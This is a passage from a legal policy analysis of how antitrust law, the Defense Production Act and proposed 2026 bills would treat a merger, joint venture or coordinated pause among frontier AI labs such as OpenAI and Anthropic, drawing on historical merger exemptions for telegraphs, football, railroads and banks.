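The plaintiff would cite the du Pont case, in which the Supreme Court judged the threat to competition at the time of the lawsuit. On that view, the merged lab would need a defence for as long as it held the combined assets, but its defence might expire after five years. No court has decided this question. The five-year limit also suggests that Congress had in mind arrangements that companies could end. Tanker owners can leave an agreement and keep their ships, but merged labs would have no separate businesses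 to return to.

**Less anticompetitive means.** The Attorney General would have to state in writing that nothing less restrictive than a merger could reasonably work. Deal B is an obvious alternative, and would also be one if the labs claimed efficiencies in an ordinary merger case. The government could also buy models from both labs, or order computing capacity for one of them.

The Attorney General might reply that labs would never share their best methods with a company they still competed against. A stronger argument, from supporters who worry about safety, is that the race between labs is itself the threat and continues as long as the labs are separate. But an agreement on common safety tests or slower releases would reduce the pressure to race without combining the companies. The Attorney General would have to explain why such an agreement was not enough.

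An Attorney General whom the president can fire might sign the finding anyway. In the Hewlett Packard Enterprise case, the Justice Department's leaders overrode their own antitrust lawyers. But a published finding would give opponents a specific document to challenge. A state could ask a court to set the finding aside as arbitrary, or could sue under section 7 and argue that the merged lab had not proved the government followed the statute. It is hard to say how closely a judge would examine a finding that involved national security.

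All known agreements since 1975 have left their participants as separate companies. The labs' lawyers would take a serious risk by letting Deal A close with only section 708 for protection.

### A joint training project

Deal B, the joint venture, resembles the arrangements that Congress wrote section 708 to cover. For example, the Department of War might sponsor an agreement under which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would train a model to find weaknesses in military networks. A plan of action could state how many chips each lab would contribute, which researchers would take part, who would hold the weights and who could use the finished model. The B-47 bomber agreement of the 1950s worked in much the same way.

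The Attorney General could approve a narrow plan more easily than a broad one. If the model were for government use only, the labs would have little reason to discuss their commercial business. If each lab could also sell the model to its own customers, the plan would have to let each set its own prices, because a joint price would harm competition more without making the country safer. An agreement on when to release the commercial versions would need its own explanation.

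Daily supervision would be difficult because the rules require notice of each meeting and a federal employee in attendance. Shipping companies can meet a few times a year to plan for a war, but researchers training a model together may talk dozens of times a day. The sponsor would have to decide which conversations counted as meetings and would probably need to place technically skilled officials inside the project. If the labs' staff kept making joint decisions without those officials, a plaintiff could argue that nobody was actively supervising.

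After five years, the labs would have to stop working together or get the agreement renewed. Each could presumably keep using its copy of the weights, since using a model alone requires no new agreement. The researchers would also remember what they had learned from their competitors. The harm to competition in research, which was the Justice Department's objection to the aircraft patent pool, could therefore outlast the agreement.

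Section 708 might also cover an agreement among labs to slow down. That would have been hard to argue before 2009, because the statute referred to expanding productive capacity. The test is now only whether the agreement helps provide for the national defence. A president who believed that a rushed model could cause a military disaster could therefore propose a joint pause, which would need the same findings and supervision as joint training. Some bills introduced in 2026 would address this kind of coordination directly.

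### The Act's expiry date

Section 708 has no expiry date, but most of the Act does. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, by the Congressional Research Service's count. It has let the Act lapse twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The next deadline was 30 September 2026.

Congress met that deadline with a stopgap spending law. The Senate passed it by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August, the House passed it by 370 to 48 on 1 September, and the president signed it the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The law extended the Defense Production Act only until 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Division A*. The government was still using the Act in October, when Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*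 (2026) reported new money for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

On 3 December, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step towards combining another stopgap with the annual defence policy bill. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that talks were progressing but had not produced a deal, partly because of disagreement over Iran. If the Act lapsed on 11 December, the president would lose the power to give companies priority orders, but officials could still sponsor voluntary agreements. However, the Act's definition of national defence would also lapse, and a plaintiff might use its absence to question any agreement made during the lapse.

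A longer renewal is in H.R. 7688, the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the expiring powers until 30 September 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. The Congressional Research Service does not list any change to the antitrust defence among its main provisions. Other parts would affect AI companies:

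- The president could give priority orders only to deal with a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.
- A new subcommittee on emerging technology would study how AI and other fields affect national defence.
- The government could not use the Act to buy shares if it would end up with 15% or more of a company.

A recent use of the Act prompted the proposed limit on shares. In July 2025 the mining company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its preferred stock, putting the department on course to become the company's largest shareholder. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be below the proposed limit. Deal C, in which the government buys the labs' assets, would not involve shares, but it would cost far more than the Act's budget. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested about $30.4 billion for all its work under the Act, roughly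 2% of Anthropic's value in November.

### What the president can order

No company has to join a voluntary agreement, and section 708 sets no penalty for refusing. Title I of the Act, however, lets the president order companies to accept government contracts and perform them before other work, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Wilfully disobeying orders under Title I is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

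The government could use its Title I powers to order chips from Nvidia for delivery ahead of every private customer, or to require a cloud company to serve a national AI project first. A lab that depended on the same data centres might fall behind. But Title I covers what companies supply, not who owns them, so a president could not use a priority order to make Anthropic's directors approve a merger or its shareholders sell their stock.

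Section 707 protects anyone who complies with an order under the Act from liability for resulting damages or penalties. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an airline sued an aircraft maker that had delivered dozens of jets late because it put military orders for the Vietnam War first. Officials had often asked for this priority informally instead of issuing written orders. A federal appeals court held that informal requests could excuse the delays, and overturned the jury's award.

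The labs could not rely on *Eastern* to defend a merger, because that case concerned a broken contract and, under section 708, no other part of the Act creates an antitrust defence. A cloud company that obeyed an order to serve the government first would seldom need such a defence, because it would not have made an agreement with a rival. Two labs that merged after an informal request from the White House would be in the same position as the oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum*.

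### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, a frontier lab. Anthropic's contract let the military use its Claude models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. On 24 February the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the end of that week to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department might invoke the Act or declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems.

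Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk. The government did not carry out the threat to use the Act.

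Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction against the government's measures later that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation the Pentagon had made under a different statute. These cases concerned the ban and the designations, so they did not test what Title I can require of an AI company.

The answer might depend on whether Anthropic's restrictions were in its contract or in the model itself. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply. If the restrictions were only in the contract, the government could argue that it was ordering the same Claude that Anthropic already sold, on different terms. If Anthropic would have had to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks, the company could argue that the government was ordering a new product. Courts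 have rarely had to decide this question, since most priority orders are for goods that the supplier already makes, such as engines or steel.

The dispute also affects how voluntary an agreement under section 708 would be. A lab that had watched the government cut off a competitor might take part in a joint project to avoid the same treatment. Section 708 does not define how much pressure makes an agreement involuntary. A participant would have little reason to raise the issue, because doing so would undermine its own antitrust defence. But a customer suing over the project might argue that a company that joined under threat had not entered a voluntary agreement.

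### The limit set by *Youngstown*

If the labs refused to combine and Title I could not make them, a president might claim the power to force them without a statute. President Truman tested such a claim in April 1952, during the Korean War, when he ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the steel mills. Truman told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government.

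Congress had given Truman other options. The Defense Production Act still let him requisition property, but the government's lawyers called the procedure too cumbersome and slow for the crisis. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting presidents seize companies to settle labour disputes. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure.

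Courts now rely mostly on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, whose 1941 letter had protected the wartime industry committees. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and "at its lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress. In that last situation, the president can win only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone.

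An executive order forcing OpenAI and Anthropic to merge would very probably fall into the weakest group. Congress has prohibited mergers that may substantially lessen competition, let the power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and made agreements under section 708 voluntary. The president could cite the role of commander in chief, but Truman made that argument during the Korean War and lost. Steel was also needed for almost every weapon the army was using in Korea, so it was more closely connected to the fighting than most of what AI labs sell.

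## How Congress has exempted mergers by statute

Congress can exempt a merger from the antitrust laws by statute. It has done so for telegraph companies, football leagues, railroads and banks, and in the 1970s it combined several bankrupt railroads into a new company it designed. Any of these laws could be a model for a merger of frontier labs, but Congress would have to word the exemption carefully because courts read antitrust exemptions narrowly.

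The Supreme Court read one such exemption narrowly in a shipping case. A 1916 law exempted agreements between shipping lines from antitrust law once a federal commission approved them. In the early 1970s Pacific Far East Line agreed to buy the ships of a competitor, Oceanic Steamship, and the commission approved the purchase. In *Federal Maritime Commission v. Seatrain Lines* (1973), the Court held that the commission had no power to approve it. The exemption covered agreements that companies carried out over time under the commission's supervision, and a one-time purchase of assets left nothing to supervise. A plaintiff challenging a merger that relied on section 708 of the Defense Production Act would cite this case, because that section also protects agreements under continuing supervision.

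### The telegraph merger of 1943

Western Union and its smaller, loss-making rival Postal Telegraph ran duplicate networks while losing customers to the telephone. TIME reported that Congress took more than ten years to grant the exemption they needed to merge, and that the companies agreed on a deal less than ten weeks later. A Senate committee had recommended the exemption in 1941 after studying the industry's problems, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of The Western Union Telegraph Co* (1970). The exemption became law on 6 March 1943.

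In a 1943 act, Congress let telegraph companies apply to the FCC for approval to merge, rather than approving the merger itself. The FCC had to hold a public hearing and notify the employees' unions and various officials. It could approve a merger that met the law's terms and served the public interest. After approval, "any law or laws making consolidations and mergers unlawful shall not apply" (quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Commercial T. Union, AFL v. Western Union T. Co*, 1943). The act defined a merger broadly to include buying all or part of another company's property, or control of that company, so the companies could choose almost any legal form.

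Several conditions made up for the lost competition. Employees who had joined by the start of March 1941 kept their jobs for at least four years without a pay cut. Newer employees got severance pay if they lost their jobs because of the merger. According to the Heinl Radio Business Letter (1943), the War Manpower Commission ruled that Postal employees who moved to Western Union had not been laid off, partly because the merger terms protected their rights. The law barred carriers from ending or reducing service to a community unless the FCC certified that the public would not suffer. Western Union also had to sell its overseas cables and divide outgoing overseas telegrams among the international carriers under an agreed formula.

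The FCC approved the merger that autumn. It gave Western Union a near-monopoly on domestic telegrams but did not solve the industry's problems. When the FCC let the company raise its rates in June 1946, it said there were serious questions about whether Western Union could stay solvent. Western Union still owned the cables in August 1962, when senators held a hearing on a bill to drop the requirement that it sell them (Senate Commerce Committee, *Removal of Divestment Requirement of Section 222 of Communications Act of 1934*, 1962). It sold them in 1963, 20 years after the merger. Congress had left the deadline to the FCC, and compliance with a condition on merged AI labs could be delayed in the same way if the statute set no date.

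The exemption also stayed in force after it had served its purpose. Because it covered telegraph companies in general, Western Union used it again in 1970 to buy the telephone companies' teletypewriter exchange service (a network for sending typed messages) for about $85 million. Congress replaced the provision in 1981.

Postal Telegraph was a weak company in a declining industry, so members of Congress could believe that the merger would do customers little harm. Supporters of a merger between OpenAI and Anthropic would have to ask Congress to give up competition between two strong companies.

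### The football merger of 1966

In June 1966, the National Football League (NFL) and the American Football League announced a merger that would end their bidding against each other for players. The leagues wanted protection from antitrust suits, but Emanuel Celler, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, held up their bill. Its supporters in the Senate attached it to a tax bill that Celler's committee did not control, which suspended a credit for business investment. Two of the exemption's main backers, Senator Russell Long and Representative Hale Boggs, came from Louisiana, and the NFL announced a new team for New Orleans on 1 November. The tax bill, including the exemption, became law a week later.

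The exemption is one sentence long. Under the U.S. Code (2011), the antitrust laws do not apply to an agreement by which two or more football leagues "combine their operations in expanded single league". The exemption holds only if the agreement "increases rather than decreases the number of professional football clubs so operating" and its provisions are directly relevant to the combination. No regulator had to approve the merger. The leagues easily met the condition on the number of clubs, growing from 24 clubs in 1966 to 26 by 1968.

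The leagues got their exemption in five months, compared with more than ten years for the telegraph companies. A White House in a hurry might copy the method by attaching an exemption for AI labs to a spending bill or the annual defence bill. But the football exemption covered little beyond the merger itself. In 1978 an appeals court held that the league's 1968 draft, in which clubs divided up the new players, had violated section 1 of the Sherman Act. In *American Needle* the Supreme Court likewise treated the clubs as competitors when they licensed their logos together. The clubs were still separate businesses, as the labs would be under Deal B. A law that let the labs form a joint venture would therefore not automatically protect their later agreements within it.

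### Railroads

Congress has replaced antitrust review of railroad mergers with approval by a regulator, the Surface Transportation Board. The U.S. Code's *Scope of authority* makes the Board's authority exclusive. Once the Board approves a merger, the participating railroads are exempt from antitrust law and from "all other law, including State and municipal law". The exemption applies as far as necessary for them to carry out the merger and "hold, maintain, and operate property" acquired through it. A majority of each company's voting shares must still approve the merger, so the Board cannot force one on unwilling owners.

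"All other law" reaches well beyond antitrust. In *Norfolk & Western Railway Company v. American Train Dispatchers Association* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held, over unions' objections, that the phrase released merged railroads from their labour contracts. Judges will therefore enforce a broad exemption if Congress writes one. If Congress used the same phrase in a law for AI labs, the law might also remove California's and Delaware's power to block a merger through their supervision of the OpenAI Foundation. The telegraph law's wording would not affect that power, because charity law does not make mergers unlawful.

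The largest railroad merger ever proposed is now before the Board. Union Pacific agreed in July 2025 to buy Norfolk Southern for $85 billion. Together they would have more than 50,000 miles of track in 43 states and carry about 40% of US rail freight, according to Daily Voice's *Senators, AGs Oppose Union Pacific-Norfolk Southern Merger* (2026). The review has already been slow:

- In January 2026 the Board rejected the first application as incomplete.
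- On 28 May it accepted a revised application but suspended the case until the railroads supplied more information.
- On 18 August it restarted the case, and in September it unanimously refused to dismiss the application, as Union Pacific (2026) announced.
- Most comments were due on 18 November, and replies are due on 16 February 2027, according to the Surface Transportation Board's *STB Adopts Procedural Schedule for Consideration of UP-NS Merger* (2026).
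- The earliest date for a final decision is the second half of 2027, according to Railfan & Railroad's *STB Sets Timeline For Merger Review*.

The Board asks whether a merger is consistent with the public interest. Under rules it adopted in 2001, two of the largest railroads must also show that their merger would enhance competition. The Justice Department may comment and testify, but the Board gives its views no special weight (Eichelberger 2026, *Union Pacific-Norfolk Southern merger to be assessed based on public interest*). States also cannot bring their own case under section 7, which is how they usually challenge a merger. In November, attorneys general from 20 states and the District of Columbia asked the Board to reject the Union Pacific-Norfolk Southern merger. If the Board approved it, they could ask a court to review the decision.

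Customers can take part too, though they may be afraid to. In March, Union Pacific's chief executive, Jim Vena, suggested raising rates by an extra 3% to 4% for customers who opposed the merger, which the company said was a joke. *Ya Gotta Read All The Comments* (Mathews, 2026), a summary by an opponent of the merger, counts more than 130 new filings. A competing railroad said it had found over 310 errors and corrections in the applicants' traffic analysis. Some unions support the merger after winning job guarantees, while those opposing it say they represent more than 70% of the two railroads' unionised workers.

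A president can influence such a review. In August 2025 President Trump fired Robert Primus, a Democratic member of the Board, and about two weeks later said the merger sounded good to him. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the remaining members probably have little protection from dismissal. But the Board still has to justify its decision with evidence from the record, and a court can review that decision. An administration that declined to sue over a merger of AI labs would not have to publish its reasons.

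### Banks

Congress passed the Bank Merger Act of 1966 in response to *Philadelphia National Bank*, in which the Supreme Court blocked a merger that a bank regulator had approved. The act kept the ordinary antitrust test and added a defence. A regulator may approve a merger that would substantially lessen competition only if the harm is "clearly outweighed in the public interest" by the merger's effect on the "convenience and needs" of the community.

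The Justice Department normally has 30 days after the approval to sue. A suit automatically halts the merger unless the court orders otherwise, and the judge decides the whole question afresh under the same test. If nobody sues in time, the merger can no longer be challenged under section 7, though the merged bank can still face a monopoly case under section 2 of the Sherman Act.

The courts did not accept the new defence automatically. In 1968 the Supreme Court overturned a ruling for two merging banks in Nashville, finding that the trial judge had not properly considered whether the weaker, poorly managed bank could have solved its problems without merging. Labs would face the same question about Deal B. Still, an AI version of this defence would let a judge consider whether a merger reduced the risk of catastrophe, which section 7 does not allow.

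### Conrail

Conrail is the main example of Congress designing the merged company itself. Penn Central, then the largest railroad in the north-east, went bankrupt in 1970, and several smaller railroads in the region failed around the same time. In a law signed in January 1974, Congress set up a planning agency, the United States Railway Association, to decide which lines would survive and who would run them. Its final system plan took effect in 1975 after neither house of Congress voted to reject it. In April 1976 Conrail took over most of the bankrupt companies' lines.

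The U.S. Code's *Relationship to other laws* makes the antitrust laws "inapplicable" to "any action taken to formulate or implement the final system plan", provided that the action complied with the plan. The law defines the antitrust laws to include those of every state, and it gives railroads no other immunity. Conrail's managers could therefore take over the lines without fear of a merger suit, but they could not legally agree with a competitor on freight rates.

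The government put billions of dollars into Conrail before the company became reliably profitable, then sold its shares to the public in 1987. Conrail resembles Deal C in that the government planned and paid for the combination, though the operating company was legally separate from the government. Unlike the AI labs, the railroads were already in bankruptcy, so courts controlled their property and the owners had little power to refuse.

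| Exemption | Who approved the merger | State antitrust law | Main duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph, 1943 | FCC | Probably displaced | Keep jobs and service, sell cables |
| Football, 1966 | Congress itself | Not mentioned | Add clubs |
| Railroads, today | Surface Transportation Board | Displaced | Obey the Board's conditions and rate rules |
| Banks, 1966 | Bank regulator, then possibly a judge | Not mentioned | Serve the community's needs |
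| Conrail, 1974 | Planning agency, subject to a veto in Congress | Displaced | Follow the system plan |

### Choices for AI labs

Congress would first have to decide which mergers to allow. If the statute named OpenAI and Anthropic, nobody could use it for a different purchase 27 years later, as Western Union did, but Congress would have to amend it if either lab dropped out. A statute covering all frontier labs would have to define them, perhaps by the computing power used to train a model, and any such threshold would soon be out of date. That statute might also let Google buy its strongest competitor, even if the drafters only meant to help smaller labs catch up.

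When Congress grants an exemption directly, as it did for football, the exemption takes effect at once, but lawmakers may know little about the deal. A regulator can hold hearings and demand documents, but the delay could seriously damage the labs. If the review took as long as the Union Pacific case, both labs would release several generations of models before they knew whether they could merge. Congress could give the regulator a deadline of, say, 90 days.

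Congress could also let a cabinet member decide. The U.S. Code's *Exemption from the antitrust laws* already lets the Secretary of Transportation exempt certain airline agreements when the public interest requires it. U.S. airlines use this exemption to set fares and schedules jointly with foreign alliance partners, so it is a closer model for Deal B than for Deal A. A cabinet member would act faster than a board, but could hardly turn down a merger the president had proposed.

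An exemption needs to address state law explicitly, because the Supreme Court held in 1989 that federal antitrust law does not displace state antitrust law. The telegraph exemption lifted "any law or laws" against mergers, but the exemption that telephone companies had until 1996, which DINF (1997) reproduces, lifted only "any Act or Acts of Congress", so a state could still have enforced its own statute. The football exemption does not mention state law, but this mattered less because California's highest court ruled in 1983 that the state's antitrust law could not apply to the NFL, since a national league needs uniform rules. AI labs would have trouble making that argument, because each can sell its models without a common set of rules.

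An exemption removes competitive pressure on prices and quality, so Congress would probably want to replace that pressure with legal duties. The FCC could regulate telegram prices because a telegram was a fairly standard product, but for a merged lab, a duty to sell access to its models on equal, published terms would be easier to enforce than a price cap. It would also protect software companies that depend on those models. If safety was the reason for the merger, the statute should also state what testing the lab must do and who checks it. Otherwise the merged lab could release models as fast as the separate labs did.

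Finally, Congress must choose how long the protection lasts. The *Emergency Railroad Act* (1933) gave antitrust relief to railroads that cooperated under a federal order, but only "so long as such order is in effect". That suits Deal B, because labs can stop working together when an order ends. A full merger needs protection that survives the exemption's repeal, or the merged lab could face a late challenge like the one against du Pont. Congress can still limit the period in which labs may apply for the exemption.

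### A statute that would permit Deal A

In plain words, a law for a merger of OpenAI and Anthropic might contain these provisions:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic may merge, in any legal form, even if the merger substantially lessens competition.
2. The Secretary of Commerce must first hold a hearing and find that the merger would make the country safer, that a joint venture could not achieve the same result, and that the benefits clearly outweigh the harm to competition.
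3. Once the Secretary approves, no federal or state antitrust law prevents the labs from completing the merger, or the merged lab from keeping and using what it acquired.
4. Antitrust law still applies to everything else the merged lab does.
5. The merged lab must sell access to its models on equal terms and pass specified safety tests before each release.
6. Anyone whom the merger would harm may ask a federal appeals court to review the approval within 60 days.
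7. The Secretary's power to approve the merger ends after two years, but an approval already given remains valid.

Leaving the words "or state" out of the third provision would be the most dangerous omission, because a single state that opposed the merger and had a suitable law could then undo much of what Congress had intended. The White House can keep the antitrust agencies from suing, and the rest of that provision would defeat a section 7 claim by a customer or a competitor. But Texas could sue under its own antitrust statute and ask a court to break up the merged lab. California would find this harder, since its Cartwright Act does not cover mergers.

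Leaving out "keeping and using" would create a less certain risk. A plaintiff could accept that the merger was lawful when it closed but argue under *du Pont* that holding the combined assets had since become illegal. The railroad law deals with this by protecting ownership and operation as well as the transaction. If the drafters wrote "agreement" where they meant "merger", the labs would face the problem in *Seatrain*.

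The fourth provision leaves section 2 of the Sherman Act in force, so a merged lab that used its power to shut out new competitors could still lose a monopoly case, and a court might break it up. Some supporters would want to remove that risk too, but then only the duties in the fifth provision would protect customers. No wording could bind the European Commission or Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, which would apply their own laws.

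### Compensation for a forced sale

If Congress went beyond an exemption and ordered Anthropic's owners to sell, it would have to pay them just compensation. The Fifth Amendment would not necessarily stop Congress from transferring the assets to another private lab. In *Kelo v. New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take homes for a private redevelopment because the plan served a public purpose. National security would very probably count as a public purpose too.

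Conrail shows how hard it can be to agree on the price. The bankrupt railroads' creditors and shareholders were to receive mainly Conrail securities, which they argued would be worth less than the property they had lost. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1974 because the owners could sue the government for any shortfall. They sued, and Penn Central settled for about $2.1 billion in 1981, nearly five years after Conrail had taken its lines. If Congress paid OpenAI's shareholders in shares of a merged lab, they could bring a similar claim, and the Treasury would bear the risk that the shares were worth too little.

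A government that takes over a running business may have to pay for more than its equipment. During the Second World War the Army took over a laundry in Omaha, and the Supreme Court held in 1949 that the owner was owed compensation for the value of its customer routes. A lab's customers and reputation could be worth far more than its data centres. Anthropic's share price would give a court a starting point for valuing the company, though a threat of seizure could push the price down before the sale.

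Congress might try to avoid paying compensation by banning a lab from training frontier models unless it joined the merger. A 2024 law required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose access to the US market. An appeals court rejected the argument that this took property without compensation, partly because the company could still sell. TikTok's parent could choose among buyers, though, subject to the government's approval. A lab with only one permitted buyer could be forced to accept almost any price, so its owners would have a stronger claim to compensation.

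### How much Congress can leave to the president

Congress may let officials decide whether a particular merger qualifies, but it must give them what the Supreme Court calls an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Court has struck down laws for lacking one only twice, both times in 1935 in cases about the National Industrial Recovery Act, the law behind the oil code in *Socony-Vacuum*. The second case, *Schechter Poultry*, concerned the president's power to approve codes of fair competition, usually drafted by trade groups, for whole industries. The Court found that the act put almost no limits on which rules he could choose.

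Merger laws have fared better in court. In 1932 the Supreme Court upheld the Interstate Commerce Commission's power to approve railroad acquisitions in the "public interest". It found the phrase specific enough because the rest of the statute tied it to adequate and efficient transport. The Court again applied the lenient version of the test in 2025, when it upheld the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies.

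A law letting the president exempt "any merger of AI companies that he considers desirable" would invite a challenge under *Schechter*. The second provision in the sketch is much safer, because it limits the merger to two companies and specifies what findings the Secretary must make. Congress could not copy the veto it had over Conrail's plan, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house cannot overturn an executive decision by itself. To reverse the Secretary's approval, Congress would have to pass a new law, which the president who had wanted the merger could veto.

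## Antitrust exemptions proposed for AI companies

In 2026, members of Congress from both parties proposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies. It would let rival labs share information about dangerous uses of AI, help each other guard against them, and agree to delay risky models. None of the drafts mentions mergers, but they define the protected help so broadly that a lawyer might try to argue that it covers a joint venture or even a merger.

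### Latta's amendment

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, drafted the exemption as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), dates from 18 June, the last day for submitting amendments according to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8800* (2026). It would protect two activities from the antitrust laws:

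- Companies could exchange "information or assistance" relating to an AI security risk, in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose.
- Companies could exchange information or assistance to coordinate a delay, or another limit on the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. They would first have to send the Attorney General and the FTC a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction.

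Latta's list of risks includes AI that helps someone build a biological or cyber weapon, disrupts critical infrastructure or escapes its operators' control. It also includes AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to any of these, and the theft of models by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

A company that relied on the exemption would have to show in court that it had more likely than not acted in good faith and for a permitted purpose. Even under the "exclusively" requirement, an "insubstantial part" of the use could serve other purposes. Any company that received information or help would also need internal controls to limit its use of them for other purposes.

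Latta added exclusions that barred companies from using the exemption to fix prices, divide up markets, monopolise a market, organise boycotts or exchange price and cost information. He applied these exclusions only to the sharing of information and assistance, not to coordinated delays. He may have left out delays because an agreement among the leading labs to withhold a model from most customers could look like a boycott or a division of the market. The exclusions might then have cancelled much of the protection for delays.

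The model for the exemption was the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that warn each other about hackers. The act's exclusions apply to everything it permits, and they also cover customer lists and plans for future competition, which Latta omitted. Labs would find it hard to negotiate a delay without revealing when they planned to release their models.

Either agency could still ask a court for an injunction if it determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Another clause would end the immunity entirely once either agency had made that determination. Read literally, that clause would let an official expose the companies to private lawsuits without first persuading a judge, so a pause that one administration welcomed could lose its protection under the next.

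### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, submitted a similar amendment to the Senate's defence bill on 13 July (Congressional Record, 2026). Ten days later they introduced a revised version as a separate bill, S. 5105, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House as H.R. 9914 the same day.

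The main change in S. 5105 concerns delays. The bill would let companies "coordinate or enter into agreements". Both defence-bill amendments protected exchanges of information for "coordinating strategies", so a plaintiff could have argued that the labs' talks were legal but the agreement they reached was not.

| | Latta's amendment | S. 5105 |
|---|---|---|
| Protected step towards a delay | Exchanging information or assistance | Coordinating or making an agreement |
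| Who must receive notice | Attorney General and FTC | Head of the Antitrust Division |
| Who could seek an injunction | Attorney General or FTC | Attorney General |
| Special ground for an injunction | Bad faith or unreasonable harm to competition | A likely overall increase in AI security risks |

Under S. 5105, the Attorney General could stop a pause that the labs had agreed to in good faith, for example by showing that the pause would help Chinese developers overtake the labs and so make misuse more likely. A customer who sued could not use this argument and would have to dispute the labs' purpose.

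Under S. 5105, the labs would not need approval. The bill has no waiting period after the notice and no expiry date, and it would keep the notices out of public records. By contrast, section 708 of the Defense Production Act requires the Attorney General to publish a finding and a federal employee to attend the companies' meetings. Subscribers harmed by a delay under S. 5105 might never learn that the labs had agreed to it.

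The sponsors have described the bill as stricter than it is. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, presents the ban on monopolisation and boycotts as a limit on the whole exemption, but in the bill it applies only to sharing. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, describes advance notice for any coordinated action, but the bill requires notice only for delays and similar limits. If the bill became law, a judge would follow its text where it conflicted with these descriptions.

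Both the amendments and S. 5105 use the 2015 act's definition of the antitrust laws. That definition includes the Sherman and Clayton Acts, as well as state antitrust laws to the extent that they are consistent with the federal ones. The exemption would therefore cover section 7 of the Clayton Act and give some protection against state lawsuits.

### Where the proposals stand

Congress had apparently enacted none of these texts by early December 2026. Latta's amendment does not seem to have reached the House floor. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists floor amendments in largely alphabetical order, and Latta does not appear between Representatives Langworthy and Lee, where his name would be expected. The House passed its defence bill in July, according to the House Republican Conference's *House Republicans Pass FY2027 NDAA to Rebuild America's Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

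The Senate clerk recorded the Schiff and Banks amendment as lying on the table, which meant that senators could still call it up. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation. The full Senate had apparently not passed its bill by mid-October, since *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the House's bill with a Senate committee's version. Negotiators were still working on the defence bill on 3 December, so an exemption could still become law as part of it.

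The separate bills started with modest support. AIP's bill tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists one cosponsor for S. 5105 and nine for H.R. 9914, five Republicans and four Democrats.

### Could a joint venture or a merger fit?

All the drafts define "assistance" to include software, hardware, data, personnel "and other resources". Deal A, the full merger, would involve every kind of assistance listed, because one lab would give the other its model weights, chips, training data and researchers. The exclusions do not mention acquisitions or section 7. A merger that gave a company 35% of the market could violate section 7 without amounting to monopolisation, so the exclusions alone would not disqualify it from the exemption.

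The labs would fail the purpose requirement. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from subscribers and business customers, and continuing to sell to them would be far more than an insubstantial part of the merger's purpose. The merged lab would also have to limit its use of what it received, and it could hardly show that it had kept Anthropic's researchers from working on ordinary chatbots.

The rules on delays allow a more inventive argument because they do not ban monopolising. If OpenAI and Anthropic notified the Justice Department that they would merge and close one of their two training programmes, they could describe the merger as an agreement to limit the development of AI. S. 5105 would support this argument better than Latta's amendment because it protects agreements as well as the exchanges that lead to them.

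A court would very probably reject the argument that a clause about postponing model releases also permits a merger. The merger would still have a commercial purpose, and judges read exemptions narrowly. *Seatrain* is the obvious precedent, and when Congress wanted to exempt the telegraph merger, it did so expressly. The Supreme Court also said in *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) that Congress does not "hide elephants in mouseholes". Congress would be unlikely to put permission to combine two of the world's most valuable private developers in such a clause.

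For Deal B, the joint venture, the answer depends on what the labs do together.

| Joint activity | Would S. 5105 probably protect it? |
|---|---|
| Warning each other about attempts to copy their models | Yes |
| Lending staff and chips for tests of biological weapons risks | Yes, with controls on other uses |
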